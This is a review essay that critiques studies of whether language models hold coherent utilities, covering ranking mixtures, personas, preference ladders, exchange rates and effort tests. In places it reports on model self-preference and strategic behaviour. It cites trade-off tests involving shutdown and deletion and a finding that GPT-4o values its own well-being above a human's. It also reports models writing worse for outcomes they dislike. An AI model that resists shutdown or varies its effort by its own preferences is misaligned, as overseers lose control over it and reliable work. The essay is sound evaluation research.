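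When noise is correlated, the utilities of similar items rise and fall together. If a language model is sometimes harsher on everyone who crosses illegally, the mixture may represent this as two components, one harsh and one lenient. Statistical models have long allowed for such correlations. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review by Manuela Cattelan, notes that Thurstone's original model included correlations, and describes a later extension that accounts for both transitive choices and systematic departures from transitivity.

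A more detailed model of errors is another possible alternative. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates both the preferences of models instructed to play personas with particular priorities and how their decisions fall short of those preferences. Estimating both predicted held-out decisions better in every game than assuming the instructed preferences and fitting only the errors. The study does not settle how many rankings a model has, but it illustrates how much results can depend on the assumed errors.

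The effective counts do not match the violations well either. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the count is 1.00, so the mixture adds nothing to a single ranking. Yet all eight have a significant excess deficit within fixed wordings and orders. Their excess averages 0.033, compared with 0.041 for the other combinations. OLMo 3 7B on half-lives has a single component and an excess of 0.077, one of the largest in the study. Something other than several rankings must be causing the violations in these eight cases, and it could also be causing violations in the rest.

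The held-out gains do not closely match the component counts. By Chawla and colleagues' own counts, five of the seven models have several components for jokes, and four have several for city populations. Yet they attribute the small gains on both topics to answers that nearly fit a single component.

Pooling the data across conditions weakens the argument further. Chawla and colleagues tested for violations within each wording and order, but they fitted the mixture to the total wins over all eight conditions. If a model has one ranking when it plays a comedian and another when it does not, the fitted mixture will have two components with equal weights, for an effective count of 2. A difference in rankings between the two presentation orders could have the same effect. GPT-OSS has effective counts of 2.00 and 1.99 on two tasks, which is consistent with two equal components, though three or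 more components with unequal weights can give the same number. Fitting the mixture separately to each condition would show whether the components still appear without pooling.

Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not independently validated the components. They suggest looking for corresponding differences in the models' written reasoning or internal activations. They say the models behave "as if" their choices came from a mixture of several orderings, but do not claim that this mixture is the mechanism.

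### Why Wasson and colleagues found few mixtures

Wasson and colleagues found that only 13 of their 60 sets of moral choices fit any mixture of rankings, which seems to contradict the case for mixtures. The two studies differ in almost every part of the design:

| | Chawla and colleagues | Wasson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Items compared | 50 per task | 7 per set |
| Data | Sampled answers, after reasoning in some models | First-token probabilities, without reasoning |
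| Wordings and orders | Eight combinations, pooled for the mixture | One wording, each order separate |
| Permitted mixture | Up to five components with noise | Any weights on all 5,040 rankings |
| Standard | Better predictions than a single ranking | Exact fit |

The coin tosses don't make Chawla and colleagues' model more permissive. A mixture of rankings can reproduce both coin tosses and Bradley–Terry choices, so every set of probabilities that the mixture Bradley–Terry model can produce would pass Wasson and colleagues' test.

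The two studies treat mismatches between a statistical model and the data differently. Sampled answers contain chance variation, so Chawla and colleagues expect some distance between predicted and observed proportions and ask only which model comes closer. Wasson and colleagues' test of token probabilities allows no error, so even a tiny violation counts as a failure. A mixture of rankings can predict a language model's choices better than a single ranking without fitting them exactly.

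Pooling also explains some of the disagreement. Averaging made most of the models Wasson and colleagues tested fit a mixture, and pooling gives Chawla and colleagues' mixture the same advantage from the start.

The triangle inequality could connect the two studies. Chawla and colleagues test a condition that a single score implies, but they don't test the triangle inequality, which every mixture of rankings implies. Suppose GPT-OSS chose the athlete over the executive 60% of the time, the executive over the old woman 60% of the time, and the old woman over the athlete 90% of the time. The left side of the inequality would be 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1, and no mixture of rankings could explain the cycle. With 55% for the first two pairs, the left side would be exactly 1, the most that a mixture allows. Chawla and colleagues could check the inequality within each wording and order using the answers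 they already have. Wasson and colleagues' published probabilities could also be used to calculate how far each of the 47 failing sets is from the nearest mixture.

### Personas as a source of several rankings

Chawla and colleagues suggest that training could give a language model several rankings. Models learn first from text by millions of people with incompatible values, and then from the judgments of many annotators. On this view, the resulting model is a "parliament of thoughts" instead of a single agent. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) contrasts a similar view, that a language model is a superposition of many possible characters, with Mazeika and colleagues' claim that stable values emerge as models become more capable.

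The most detailed account of this kind comes from three researchers at the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*. It has three stages:

1. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text by and about many people and fictional characters. To do this well, it has to represent their goals, beliefs and traits. Marks and colleagues call these simulated characters personas.
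2. In post-training, developers train the model to give certain replies as a character called the Assistant. Each example works like evidence about that character. If the Assistant gives an honest answer, versions of the Assistant that would have done so gain weight, and the others lose it.
3. The result is still a distribution over versions of the Assistant. Chance and the content of the conversation can affect which version appears.

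The persona selection model therefore does not require the Assistant to be a single, coherent persona in every context. If versions of the Assistant rank outcomes differently, their pooled choices could look like a mixture of rankings. But the account gives no basis for predicting how many rankings to expect, so it is compatible with both Gemma 4's single component on moral dilemmas and DeepSeek's nearly five.

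Some evidence suggests that personas have different rankings. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had models choose which of two tasks to complete, then fitted separate utilities for the default Assistant and for several personas set by a prompt. In Gemma 3 27B, the utilities of an "evil" persona correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's.

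Gilg and colleagues also looked for these preferences in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They found a direction that predicts the Assistant's utilities. The same direction predicted the evil persona's own utilities from that persona's activations, though only weakly, with a correlation of 0.24. Pushing the activations along this direction for one task, and against it for the other, raised the chance of choosing the first task from about 5% to about 95% on average across six personas. So the personas share part of the mechanism they use to evaluate tasks, even when they disagree about which tasks are good. But Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of an underlying preference common to all of them.

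The language model adopted these personas because it was prompted to. The experiment shows that one language model can produce several rankings, but not that it switches between them when the prompt stays the same, as the mixture model assumes.

Marks and colleagues also found evidence that preferences may not belong only to the Assistant. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message announcing a coin toss, where heads would lead to a task the model likes and tails to one it dislikes. Although it was writing the user's words, the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pretrained model it was made from typically gave both outcomes about equal probability across many versions of the experiment. If preferences learned in post-training can affect text outside the Assistant's replies, they may not change completely when the persona changes.

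### Telling personas from sensitivity to context

A single persona can also make different choices in different situations. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona by characteristics that persist across everything one speaker writes. Someone may write formally at work and casually with friends without becoming a different person, as long as their values stay the same. A model that ranks jokes differently when it plays a professional comedian may be applying the same values to a different job.

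*R²A* (2026), a paper on making models follow persona instructions, describes behavior as an average over personas whose weights depend on the context. For pairwise choices in context c, this becomes

P(x over y in c) = Σ wₖ(c) Pₖ(x over y),

where wₖ(c) is the weight of persona k in that context. If the number of personas is unlimited, this formula can describe any pattern of choices, because every wording could have a persona of its own. The persona account makes testable predictions only if a few personas recur in many contexts.

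Suppose a model has two personas. The first chooses a over b 90% of the time and c over d 20% of the time, while the second does so 30% and 80% of the time. If a new wording gives 60% for a over b, the two personas must have equal weights, so the model should choose c over d 50% of the time. A new wording changes only the weights, so the choice rates for all pairs must change together. If the model were instead sensitive to context in some general way, a wording could change the rate for one pair and leave the others alone. A researcher could estimate the personas from some wordings, then use a few answers under a new wording to predict the rest.

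Sensitivity to context explains why a model's answers differ between prompts, but it would not explain why the same prompt leads to one ranking in some runs and another in others. That variation could come from a persona picked by chance, but only in a model that reasons before answering. A researcher could copy the early reasoning from one run, ask a separate question after each copy, and check whether the answers fit one ranking.

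If values are part of a persona, the version of a model that protects executives in the moral dilemmas should also show related preferences on other topics. Chawla and colleagues fitted each task separately, so their components cannot be matched across tasks.

Comparing a model before and after post-training would test the selection part of the account. If post-training selects among existing personas, it should mostly change how much weight the model gives to rankings it already had, rather than create new ones. OLMo 3 would suit this test because its developers have released versions from different stages of training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions in OLMo 3's activations for four character traits within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and these directions could still steer the model after post-training. Researchers could test whether rankings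 of outcomes also persist by giving each version the same pairs to choose between.

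## Changing the options to see whether the ranking holds

All of these studies compare options from a fixed list. One or more rankings fitted to such a list may not show what a language model would choose if one of the options became slightly better. But people usually expect a value to determine that choice. For example, someone who values human happiness should prefer more of it to less.

### In what sense a utility function comes cheap

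Citing the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs, Ajayi and colleagues object to *Utility Engineering* that one can always fit a utility function to a set of pairwise choices. This is too strong for a fixed list of options, because no utility function fits a cycle of preferences. A function fitted to random answers also does not predict held-out choices.

The claim becomes true if the analyst is allowed to redescribe the options. In the cycle of the malaria cure, the park and the museum pass, the analyst can treat "the cure, when the alternative is the pass" as a separate option with its own low utility, and the cycle disappears. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes a similar move in moral philosophy, which turns an absolute ban on lying into a theory about maximizing value by having each agent assign infinite disvalue to her own lies.

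Mazeika and colleagues give each description a single utility, so their fit isn't guaranteed in this way. But it covers only the outcomes on their list. Andrews (2026) explains this limit in *Revealed Rationality* using representation theorems, which state that choices satisfy certain axioms if and only if some objective, such as a utility function, accounts for them. A model that satisfies all the axioms cannot fail any further test of rationality on the same answers. But many utility functions may fit those answers, and they can rank any option outside the data differently, since a new outcome could go in any of 501 places in a ranking of 500.

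The held-out pairs consist of outcomes that also appear in the fitting, so held-out accuracy does not test whether the ranking holds when the options change. A stronger test needs new outcomes whose place in the ranking can be predicted. One way to create them is to make an existing outcome better or worse, then check whether the model's choices change accordingly. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had already tested eight models by varying the intensity of trade-offs involving things like shutdown, deletion and restrictions on a model's capabilities. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar applied the idea to Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes.

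### Ladders with seven steps

A ladder starts from one of the original outcomes, such as "A human is happy for ten minutes", which becomes step 4. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three weaker and three stronger versions by varying one property. In this example, step 1 is a faint flicker of contentment and step 7 is the most intense happiness the person has ever felt.

Ajayi and colleagues left out outcomes that differ only in amount, such as receiving $5 or $5,000, and events that either happen or don't, such as the abolition of the Electoral College. Leaving out the amounts probably makes the test harder, since Zhou and Ackerman found that fitted utilities followed the number of lives saved almost perfectly.

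This left 146 ladders, which GPT-5.5 checked in three ways. It had to order at least 95% of the pairs of steps correctly, put all seven steps in the right order at once, and judge whether each step changed only the intended property. One hundred ladders remained after these checks. On the last check, only 9 of the 146 ladders clearly passed, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. Ajayi and colleagues did not exclude ladders for being inconclusive, so at least 91 of the final 100 may contain steps that change something besides the intended property. Step 7 of the happiness ladder, for instance, also mentions laughter, tears or an irrepressible smile.

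They then compared every step with the same 30 alternatives, such as saving one alligator from death. Each model answered each question 20 times, ten in each presentation order, at temperature 0. The seven choice proportions for one ladder and one alternative form a curve from step 1 to step 7. If a model prefers every higher step to the one below it, the curve should never fall. Each of the 16 model configurations produced 3,000 curves.

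### Mostly upward, with dips

When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the higher one 97.3% of the time on average, excluding the pretrained model GLM-4.5 Base. This rate is partly due to selection, since a ladder was kept only if another language model judged its order obvious. When steps were compared with the fixed alternatives instead, only 59.5% of curves never fell. The share ranged from 10.1% for GLM-4.5 Base to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

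A curve fails if it falls at any of its six steps up, so these scores make the disorder look greater than it is at any one step. If every step had the same independent chance of a fall, a score of 59.5% would mean a chance of about 8% at each step, and Opus's best score would mean about 4%.

Three other measures confirm that the models respond to the varied property:

- **Closeness to a one-directional curve.** Ajayi and colleagues fitted each curve with the closest one that only rises or only falls. The average R² was 0.932, where 1 is a perfect fit.
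- **Upward trend.** A Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which looks for a rising trend across ordered groups, was significant for 77.2% of curves.
- **Prediction.** They fitted a logistic regression to 80% of the pairs of step and alternative, and used it to predict choices in the rest. The average AUC was 0.918. This is the chance that the regression gives a higher probability to a trial in which the model chose the ladder outcome than to one in which it chose the alternative. With the step numbers shuffled, the AUC was 0.664. Knowing the step improved prediction significantly for 95.1% of ladders.

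The prediction test mostly stays within the fixed list. Its held-out pairs are new, but the steps and alternatives in them generally appear in other pairs used for fitting. Leaving steps 5 to 7 out of the fitting entirely and predicting them from steps 1 to 4 would come closer to testing new options.

### Does a falling curve show a cycle?

In slides about the study, Ajayi and colleagues describe any fall as an incoherent cycle in which the model prefers step 4 to step 3, step 3 to the alternative, and the alternative to step 4. This conflicts with their definition of the more valued option in a pair as the one the model chooses more often.

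Suppose a model chooses step 4 over the alternative 95% of the time, step 5 over the alternative 90% of the time, and step 5 over step 4 more than half the time. The curve falls from 95% to 90%, but the majority choices still rank step 5 first, step 4 second and the alternative last. They would form a cycle only if the curve fell below 50%. For example, if the model chose step 4 over the alternative 60% of the time and step 5 over the alternative only 40% of the time, it would usually choose step 5 over step 4, step 4 over the alternative, and the alternative over step 5.

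A fall from 95% to 90% always violates strong stochastic transitivity. Whether it violates anything else depends on how often step 5 beats step 4. Above 90%, the moderate condition fails too. Above 95%, so does the triangle inequality. If step 5 always beats step 4, the inequality becomes

1 + P(step 4 over alternative) − P(step 5 over alternative) ≤ 1,

which holds exactly when the curve does not fall between those steps.

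Models nearly always choose the higher step. Even if all their mistakes within ladders involved neighboring steps, they would still have ordered about 90% of neighboring pairs correctly. A real fall therefore often violates more than the strong condition, because a mixture of error-free rankings could not produce it. A single ranking with mistakes could produce it, for example if the model errs in 5% of its choices between step 4 and the alternative and 10% of its choices between step 5 and the alternative.

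Such uneven mistakes are plausible. Two steps of a ladder are described in similar words, so the difference is easy to see when they appear side by side. When each appears next to an alligator, the model has to weigh happiness against an animal's life twice, in separate conversations. Buchanan and Foster found a similar contrast with investments described by numbers. All twelve models they tested favored an investment with a higher return and lower risk in every comparison. But adding a third investment that was worse than both changed the odds between those two, and the change was considerable for most models.

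Incomplete preferences can also disturb a curve, because a small improvement to one option may not settle a choice between two that are hard to compare. The child with the bicycle and the pony is one example. *nudges and incomplete preferences* (2022) gives another, in which a slightly higher salary may not settle a choice between careers in philosophy and law. Similarly, a model without a preference between happiness and the alligator could stay near 50% over several steps, with small falls that mean nothing. But a model that clearly prefers step 4 to the alternative, and step 5 to step 4, should also prefer step 5 to the alternative, even if its other preferences are incomplete.

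The paper does not report how many curves contain a majority cycle. Its appendix defines a similar measure, the "erratic flip rate", but gives no results for it. This measure would also miss some cycles, because it requires more than one significant crossing of one half, and a curve that started clearly above one half and ended clearly below it would cross only once.

### Twenty answers, or two

With independent answers, chance alone would make many curves fall at some step. Ajayi and colleagues give 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% as an example of a curve that passes. If those were a model's true choice probabilities and it gave 20 independent answers at each step, the observed curve would pass only about 40% of the time.

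But the answers are not independent. At a temperature of 0, a model gives its most probable answer every time, apart from small irregularities in the computation. Repeating the same prompt ten times then adds almost nothing, and the 20 answers amount to two, one for each presentation order, so the proportion can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If the model reasons before answering, its answers can vary somewhat, because a small irregularity early on may change the rest of the text.

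Sampling noise is a poor explanation for falling curves in a model that repeats itself in this way. The repeats also distort the trend test, which counts 140 answers although there are only 14 different prompts. Suppose a model accepts only step 7, and only when the ladder outcome comes first. Its answer differs on just one of the 14 prompts, but the test counts ten acceptances, all at the top step, and gives a highly significant trend.

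If the model gives the same answer every time it sees a prompt, a fall in the curve means more than the example of 95% and 90% suggests. The curve can fall from step 4 to step 5 only if, in at least one presentation order, the model picks step 4 over the alternative but the alternative over step 5. Since the model also prefers step 5 to step 4, its individual answers form a cycle. A constant advantage for the option listed first can't explain this, because the ladder outcome is in the same position in both comparisons with the alternative.

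This may still not be a majority cycle when both orders are counted. If the model picks step 4 in both orders and step 5 in only one, the curve falls from 100% to 50%. Wasson and colleagues use these two probabilities, along with 100% for step 5 over step 4, as an example of choices that meet the weak condition but fit no mixture of rankings.

The answers also don't show how large the inconsistency is, because a temperature of 0 makes slight preferences look firm. If the probability of choosing an option falls from 51% to 49%, the preference can look completely reversed. Reading the token probabilities, or sampling repeatedly at a temperature of 1, would distinguish a small shift from a large one.

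### Curves that pass because they are flat

If an alternative is much better than all seven steps, a coherent model will reject every step, and the curve will stay at 0%. The model passes, but it would also pass if its choices didn't depend on the differences between the steps. The same is true of a curve that stays at 100%.

With reasoning on, 80.1% of Opus 4.6's curves never fell, but only 58.0% had a significant upward trend. So at least 22% of its curves never fell but had no significant upward trend, and most of these were probably flat. The table shows both measures for the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested with reasoning off and on.

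| Language model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Upward trend, reasoning off | Upward trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

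Flat curves make the models hard to compare. A model that chooses by broad category, always preferring an animal's life to a person's mood, will have more flat curves than one that weighs the two closely, so it will have fewer chances to fail. Counting only the curves that change would remove this advantage.

### The effect of reasoning

In five of the six models, reasoning raised the share of curves that never fell. The gains were 17 to 33 percentage points for the GPT-5.4 family and small for Opus and Nemotron. For GLM-4.5 Hybrid, the share dropped by almost 9 points.

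Some of the gain may come from flatter curves, because the share with an upward trend fell in all six models. Flatter curves cannot explain all of the gain for GPT-5.4 Nano. At most 25.3% of its curves both passed and had a significant trend without reasoning, compared with at least 35.0% with reasoning, even if every curve without a trend passed. The same calculation is inconclusive for Mini and the full-size GPT-5.4. Reasoning may also reduce the effect of position, as it did for DeepSeek V4 Flash in the study by Won and colleagues. That could remove some falls to or from 50%.

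The settings leave some doubt about the size of the effect. With reasoning on, the GPT-5.4 models had an output limit of 150 to 200 tokens, compared with 3,000 for the other models. If the limit included the reasoning, longer deliberations would have ended without an answer and been excluded, because Ajayi and colleagues dropped responses they could not parse. The prompt also changed to tell the model to take its time.

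*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several model families on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, the four axioms behind expected utility. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often. Some of the questions stated a clear goal, so part of that improvement may come from better calculation rather than more settled preferences.

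The gains from reasoning were smallest in the least coherent categories, religion and personal freedom, so Ajayi and colleagues suggest that reasoning brings out an order the model already has. They link the low coherence of these categories to moral disagreement in the training data. But the final set has only one ladder on religion and three on personal freedom. GPT-5.4's improvement on religion, from 7% to 10%, is a change from two curves out of 30 to three.

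### Does coherence grow with scale?

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more coherent preferences. In the GPT-5.4 family, the share of curves that never fell rose from Nano to Mini and then dropped for the full-size model, both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, at 60.0%, did slightly better than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not depend mainly on size. They conjecture that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, might make the small model more coherent.

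Three models are too few to establish a trend or rule one out, especially when they may differ in training as well as size. Differences in the number of flat curves or close decisions could also change the models' order. Andrews cites the study as a reason to call the strength of the original finding contested, which is fair. But the study doesn't overturn the correlations that Mazeika and colleagues found across many more models, using different measures.

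The low score of GLM-4.5 Base is not good evidence about scale or training either, because Ajayi and colleagues scored this model by the log-probabilities of its answers. Log-probabilities can show dips too small to change any answer at a temperature of 0. Base had a significant upward trend in 87.4% of its curves, more than GLM-4.5 Hybrid did. Ajayi and colleagues nevertheless take the contrast between the two models as strong support for the view that a pretrained model contains many personas and that later training selects from them.

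Larger models did, however, do better on the direct comparisons within ladders. In the GPT-5.4 family without reasoning, accuracy rose from 95.8% for Nano to 98.4% for Mini and 99.0% for the full-size model. With reasoning, it rose from 98.5% to 99.2% and 99.4%. The larger models were better at recognizing which of two similar outcomes is preferable, but they did not apply that order more reliably when comparing each outcome with something else. Both abilities would have to improve with scale to support the claim that values become more coherent, and a good fit to a fixed list of outcomes does not guarantee that a model applies the order reliably.

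## Whether fitted utilities predict what a model does

A language model could rank outcomes consistently without valuing any of them. For example, its choices would be transitive if it scored each description by how pleasant it sounds, or if it picked the answer it predicts most people would give.

### Rankings without values

Changing only the wording can greatly change a group's rank. When others applied Mazeika and colleagues' procedure to newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" first among groups to save from terminal illness and "illegal aliens" second from last. The two phrases usually refer to the same people, so the model was responding to the words or to what they suggest about the person asking.

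A researcher can test whether pleasant wording affects a model's ranking by describing the same outcome in pleasant and unpleasant language. If the outcome's place in the ranking stays the same, pleasantness is a poor explanation. To test whether the model is guessing what people would say, the researcher can ask it separately what most people would choose, then look at the pairs where its own choice differs.

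*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes a design that separates imitation from preference more sharply. The prompts, given to GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, describe two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that are worth the same but that people treat differently. In one study, the prompt indicates which currency people prefer. In the other, it gives an uninformative example, such as people preferring 28 Tanas to 26 Tenits, which anyone would. A model that favors Tanas only when the prompt indicates that people do is copying a human taste, while one that favors them after the uninformative example is copying a pattern in the text.

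Researchers can also tell values, pleasantness and guesses about other people apart more easily by changing the kind of question or giving the model a task.

### Lotteries, open questions and activations

Lotteries test whether the gaps between utilities mean anything. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1. Squaring these numbers gives 0, 0.25 and 1, which is the same ranking. But under the first set of numbers, an even chance of the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one, while under the second it is better. A chooser has the expected utility property if the utility of a lottery L is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

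U(L) = Σ p(o) U(o).

Mazeika and colleagues used models' choices to estimate the utility of lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They compared each lottery's utility with the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The average difference was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores. This was also true for uncertain events with no stated probabilities, where the correlation between the average difference and the MMLU score was −0.68. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the weighted average for the individual candidates.

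Valuing lotteries at their expected utility requires more than transitivity, but a model can come close on some lotteries easily. If it values an even lottery anywhere between the two outcomes, it will miss the expected utility by at most half the gap between them. A model that averages the pleasantness of the parts of a description will come closer, and its attitude to "a Democrat" will resemble its average attitude to particular Democrats. The informative lotteries are those with the same outcomes but different probabilities. If a lottery pays $100 or otherwise nothing, and the chance of winning drops from 50% to 10%, its expected utility falls four fifths of the way to the utility of getting nothing, although the description hardly changes.

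Mazeika and colleagues also looked for outcomes that models value as a means to something else. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two end states, and tested whether a starting state's utility matched the utilities of the end states it was likely to lead to. The match improved with scale, and was much worse when they substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. So the utilities reflect which outcomes usually follow from which states. But people also write approvingly of hard work, and a model could have picked up that approval without reasoning that hard work is valuable because it makes a promotion more likely.

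In the free-choice experiment, Mazeika and colleagues dropped the "A" or "B" format and asked questions such as which painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. If there were ten paintings to choose from, picking at random would match that option only 10% of the time, so the ranking carries over to a different way of asking.

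But no painting is at risk, and a model that names the most famous one will do so in both formats. Critics objected that the experiment measures only what a model says it would do. The paper's first author replied that what language models say is effectively what they do. That is a fair description of a model giving advice, but we can't infer from it how the same model would act as an agent during a real task.

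Another experiment in the paper comes closer to a causal test. Mazeika and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B to give the answers of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new pairs rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and it still answered 30.0% of the open questions with its highest-utility option, down from 36.6%. If the retraining changed which option had the highest utility and the open answers changed with it, then whatever produces the forced choices also produces the open answers, but only questions whose top option changed can test this.

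Mazeika and colleagues looked for evidence inside the models by training linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of a model's activations. The probes predicted the mean and variance of each outcome's utility from the activations produced when the model read that outcome alone. In larger models, these predictions accounted for choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices. These models therefore represent something closely related to an outcome's ranking before they have another outcome to compare it with.

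A probe trained on the ranking will find whatever correlates with it, which could still be pleasantness or popularity. The probe also shows only that the information is present in the model's activations, which contain a lot of information that plays no part in a given answer.

A researcher has to change the information to find out whether a model uses it. Gilg and colleagues pushed Gemma's activations along their preference direction and so controlled which task it chose. A push of the same size in a random direction had no effect. The method also worked when one task was harmful and the other benign. It worked best in layers earlier than those where the probe generalized best, so the layers where a preference is easiest to read are not necessarily those where it has the most influence.

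This is much better evidence that an internal evaluation drives choice than a probe alone would be. However, the model chose between tasks to perform, not between states of the world like those on Mazeika and colleagues' list.

### How a small gap becomes ten lives

The most widely discussed results in *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. They also report that the model values its own well-being above a middle-class American's.

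To calculate such rates, they fit utilities to outcomes like "N people from country X are saved", then fit a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b.

Here b is the utility of saving one person, and a is how quickly utility grows with the number saved. They leave out any group whose utilities the curve fits poorly. If two countries have the same a, the number of people from the less favored country who are worth one person from the other is

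exp(gap in b / a).

The exponential makes the ratio grow quickly. If the variances of two outcomes add up to 1, the gap in b also determines how often the model picks the favored country when one life is at stake on each side.

| Gap in b | Favored country chosen, one life each | Ratio if a = 0.3 | Ratio if a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 62% | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 76% | 10.3 | 2.7 |
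| 1.0 | 84% | 28.0 | 4.2 |

With a = 0.3, a model that picks a Japanese person over an American three times out of four seems to value one Japanese life as much as ten American ones. An error of 0.1 in the utility gap changes this ratio by 40%.

The slope matters as much as the gap. The slope, a, is small when the number of people has little effect on a model's choices, and even a faint preference between countries then gives an enormous ratio. In Zhou and Ackerman's data, DeepSeek V3.2 had utilities of −2.57 for saving one Christian and 2.49 for saving 1,000, which implies a slope of about 0.73. If two groups have different slopes, they have no single exchange rate, because the ratio depends on how many people are involved.

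A critic reran the GPT-4o experiments with the published code, then changed the wording of the prompt. The original prompt asks which of two states of the world the model would prefer, and each option mentions only the people who are saved. The critic's version adds that the people in the other option die.

| | Original wording | Deaths stated |
|---|---|---|
| US lives equal to one Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
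| Christian lives equal to one atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The critic argued that GPT-4o may have treated the original question as a choice between two pieces of news. News that an American has been cured of malaria is less welcome because it suggests that malaria has reached the United States. If so, a preference for hearing about a cure in Nigeria would not reflect how much the model values either patient.

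The paper's first author replied that the questions were meant to be about the states of the world that a piece of news implies, and that spelling out the deaths describes different states, which can have different utilities. The author also said that people die of terminal illness everywhere, so the malaria example does not apply to the prompts in the experiment. But the author agreed that models do not have a single utility function for every context, and said that letting them reason first brought the exchange rates much closer to one.

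The reply reasonably defends the utilities, but it weakens the claim about lives. If the numbers describe reactions to news, they are not rates at which GPT-4o would trade one person for another. The groups stayed in the same order after the rewording (Nigeria, Japan, the United States; and Muslims, atheists, Christians), but the size of the ratios changed, and the cause is unclear. The new prompt mentions each number twice, so GPT-4o may have given the numbers more weight. If the slope had become 3.4 times as steep, the ratio for American and Japanese lives would have fallen from 6.2 to 1.7 without any change in how the model regarded the two countries.

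The high correlations that Mazeika and colleagues found between wordings are a poor check on exchange rates, because two highly correlated sets of utilities can still imply very different rates.

Some trade-offs are sensitive to much smaller changes. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) studied how models trade money against inconvenience, such as taking a longer route for a reward. Changing one blank space in a prompt switched Gemini 2.0 Flash from accepting an offer to rejecting it, even at a temperature of 0. This was a single case, found by accident, and the model was probably close to indifferent. But an exchange rate is the ratio at which the model should be indifferent, so it depends on choices like this one.

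### Do preferred outcomes make a model try harder?

People work harder for things they care about. In June 2026, Zhou and Ackerman tested whether this also holds for seven language models whose choices fit a utility model well.

Each model was told that it was entering a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The entries were essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Each model wrote two entries for the same task. In one prompt the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking of outcomes, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models then judged which entry was better, without seeing the outcomes. They saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

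Across 8,400 pairs, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that were not ties, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant advantage.

A result like this could mean that the judges were unable to detect better work, or that the models could not vary the quality of their writing. Zhou and Ackerman therefore made three other comparisons using the same tasks and judges:

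| Comparison | Win rate of the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Told to make a maximum effort or not | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Called "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The request for effort also made the texts longer, a change that can be measured without relying on a judge's taste. Essays grew by 17 words on average and incident reports by 66. Preferred outcomes added 0.3 words to the essays and 1.6 to the reports.

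The difference in utility between the two outcomes did not significantly predict which entry won, so the incentives were not simply too small. When Zhou and Ackerman compared preferred outcomes with an ordinary good cause, a children's hospital, the preferred outcomes won 48.6% of the time. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

More than half of the 8,400 pairs ended in a tie, so the judges could have missed slight improvements, but even the upper end of the interval is a small average effect. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, and models may not respond to a competition described in a few lines of a prompt as they would to a real one. But harmful outcomes did make the writing worse in the same kind of competition, so the models' writing did depend on what it would pay for.

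The results for harmful outcomes also complicate the conclusion that preferences don't act as incentives. Models presumably rank these outcomes very low, and they wrote worse for them. In the tenth of pairs with the largest difference in utility, the preferred side won 57.3% of the time. That advantage came from the list of policies, where models seem to have written worse for policies they strongly disliked. Perhaps models try less hard for what they reject without trying harder for what they favor. Training to refuse harmful requests would produce the same pattern.

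Online summaries of the study describe these same experiments, so they add no independent evidence.

### What training does to effort

A defender of fitted utilities could reply that effort is the wrong thing to measure, because developers train models to do every task well. Similarly, a good surgeon with strong political opinions doesn't operate more carefully on patients who share them.

Asking for more effort improved the writing, so the models were not already doing their best. But training could have taught them a normal level of effort that rises when a user asks for more and does not depend on who benefits. All the controls fit this explanation. A request for maximum effort is an instruction, "world-class" is close to one, and developers train models not to help with harmful projects.

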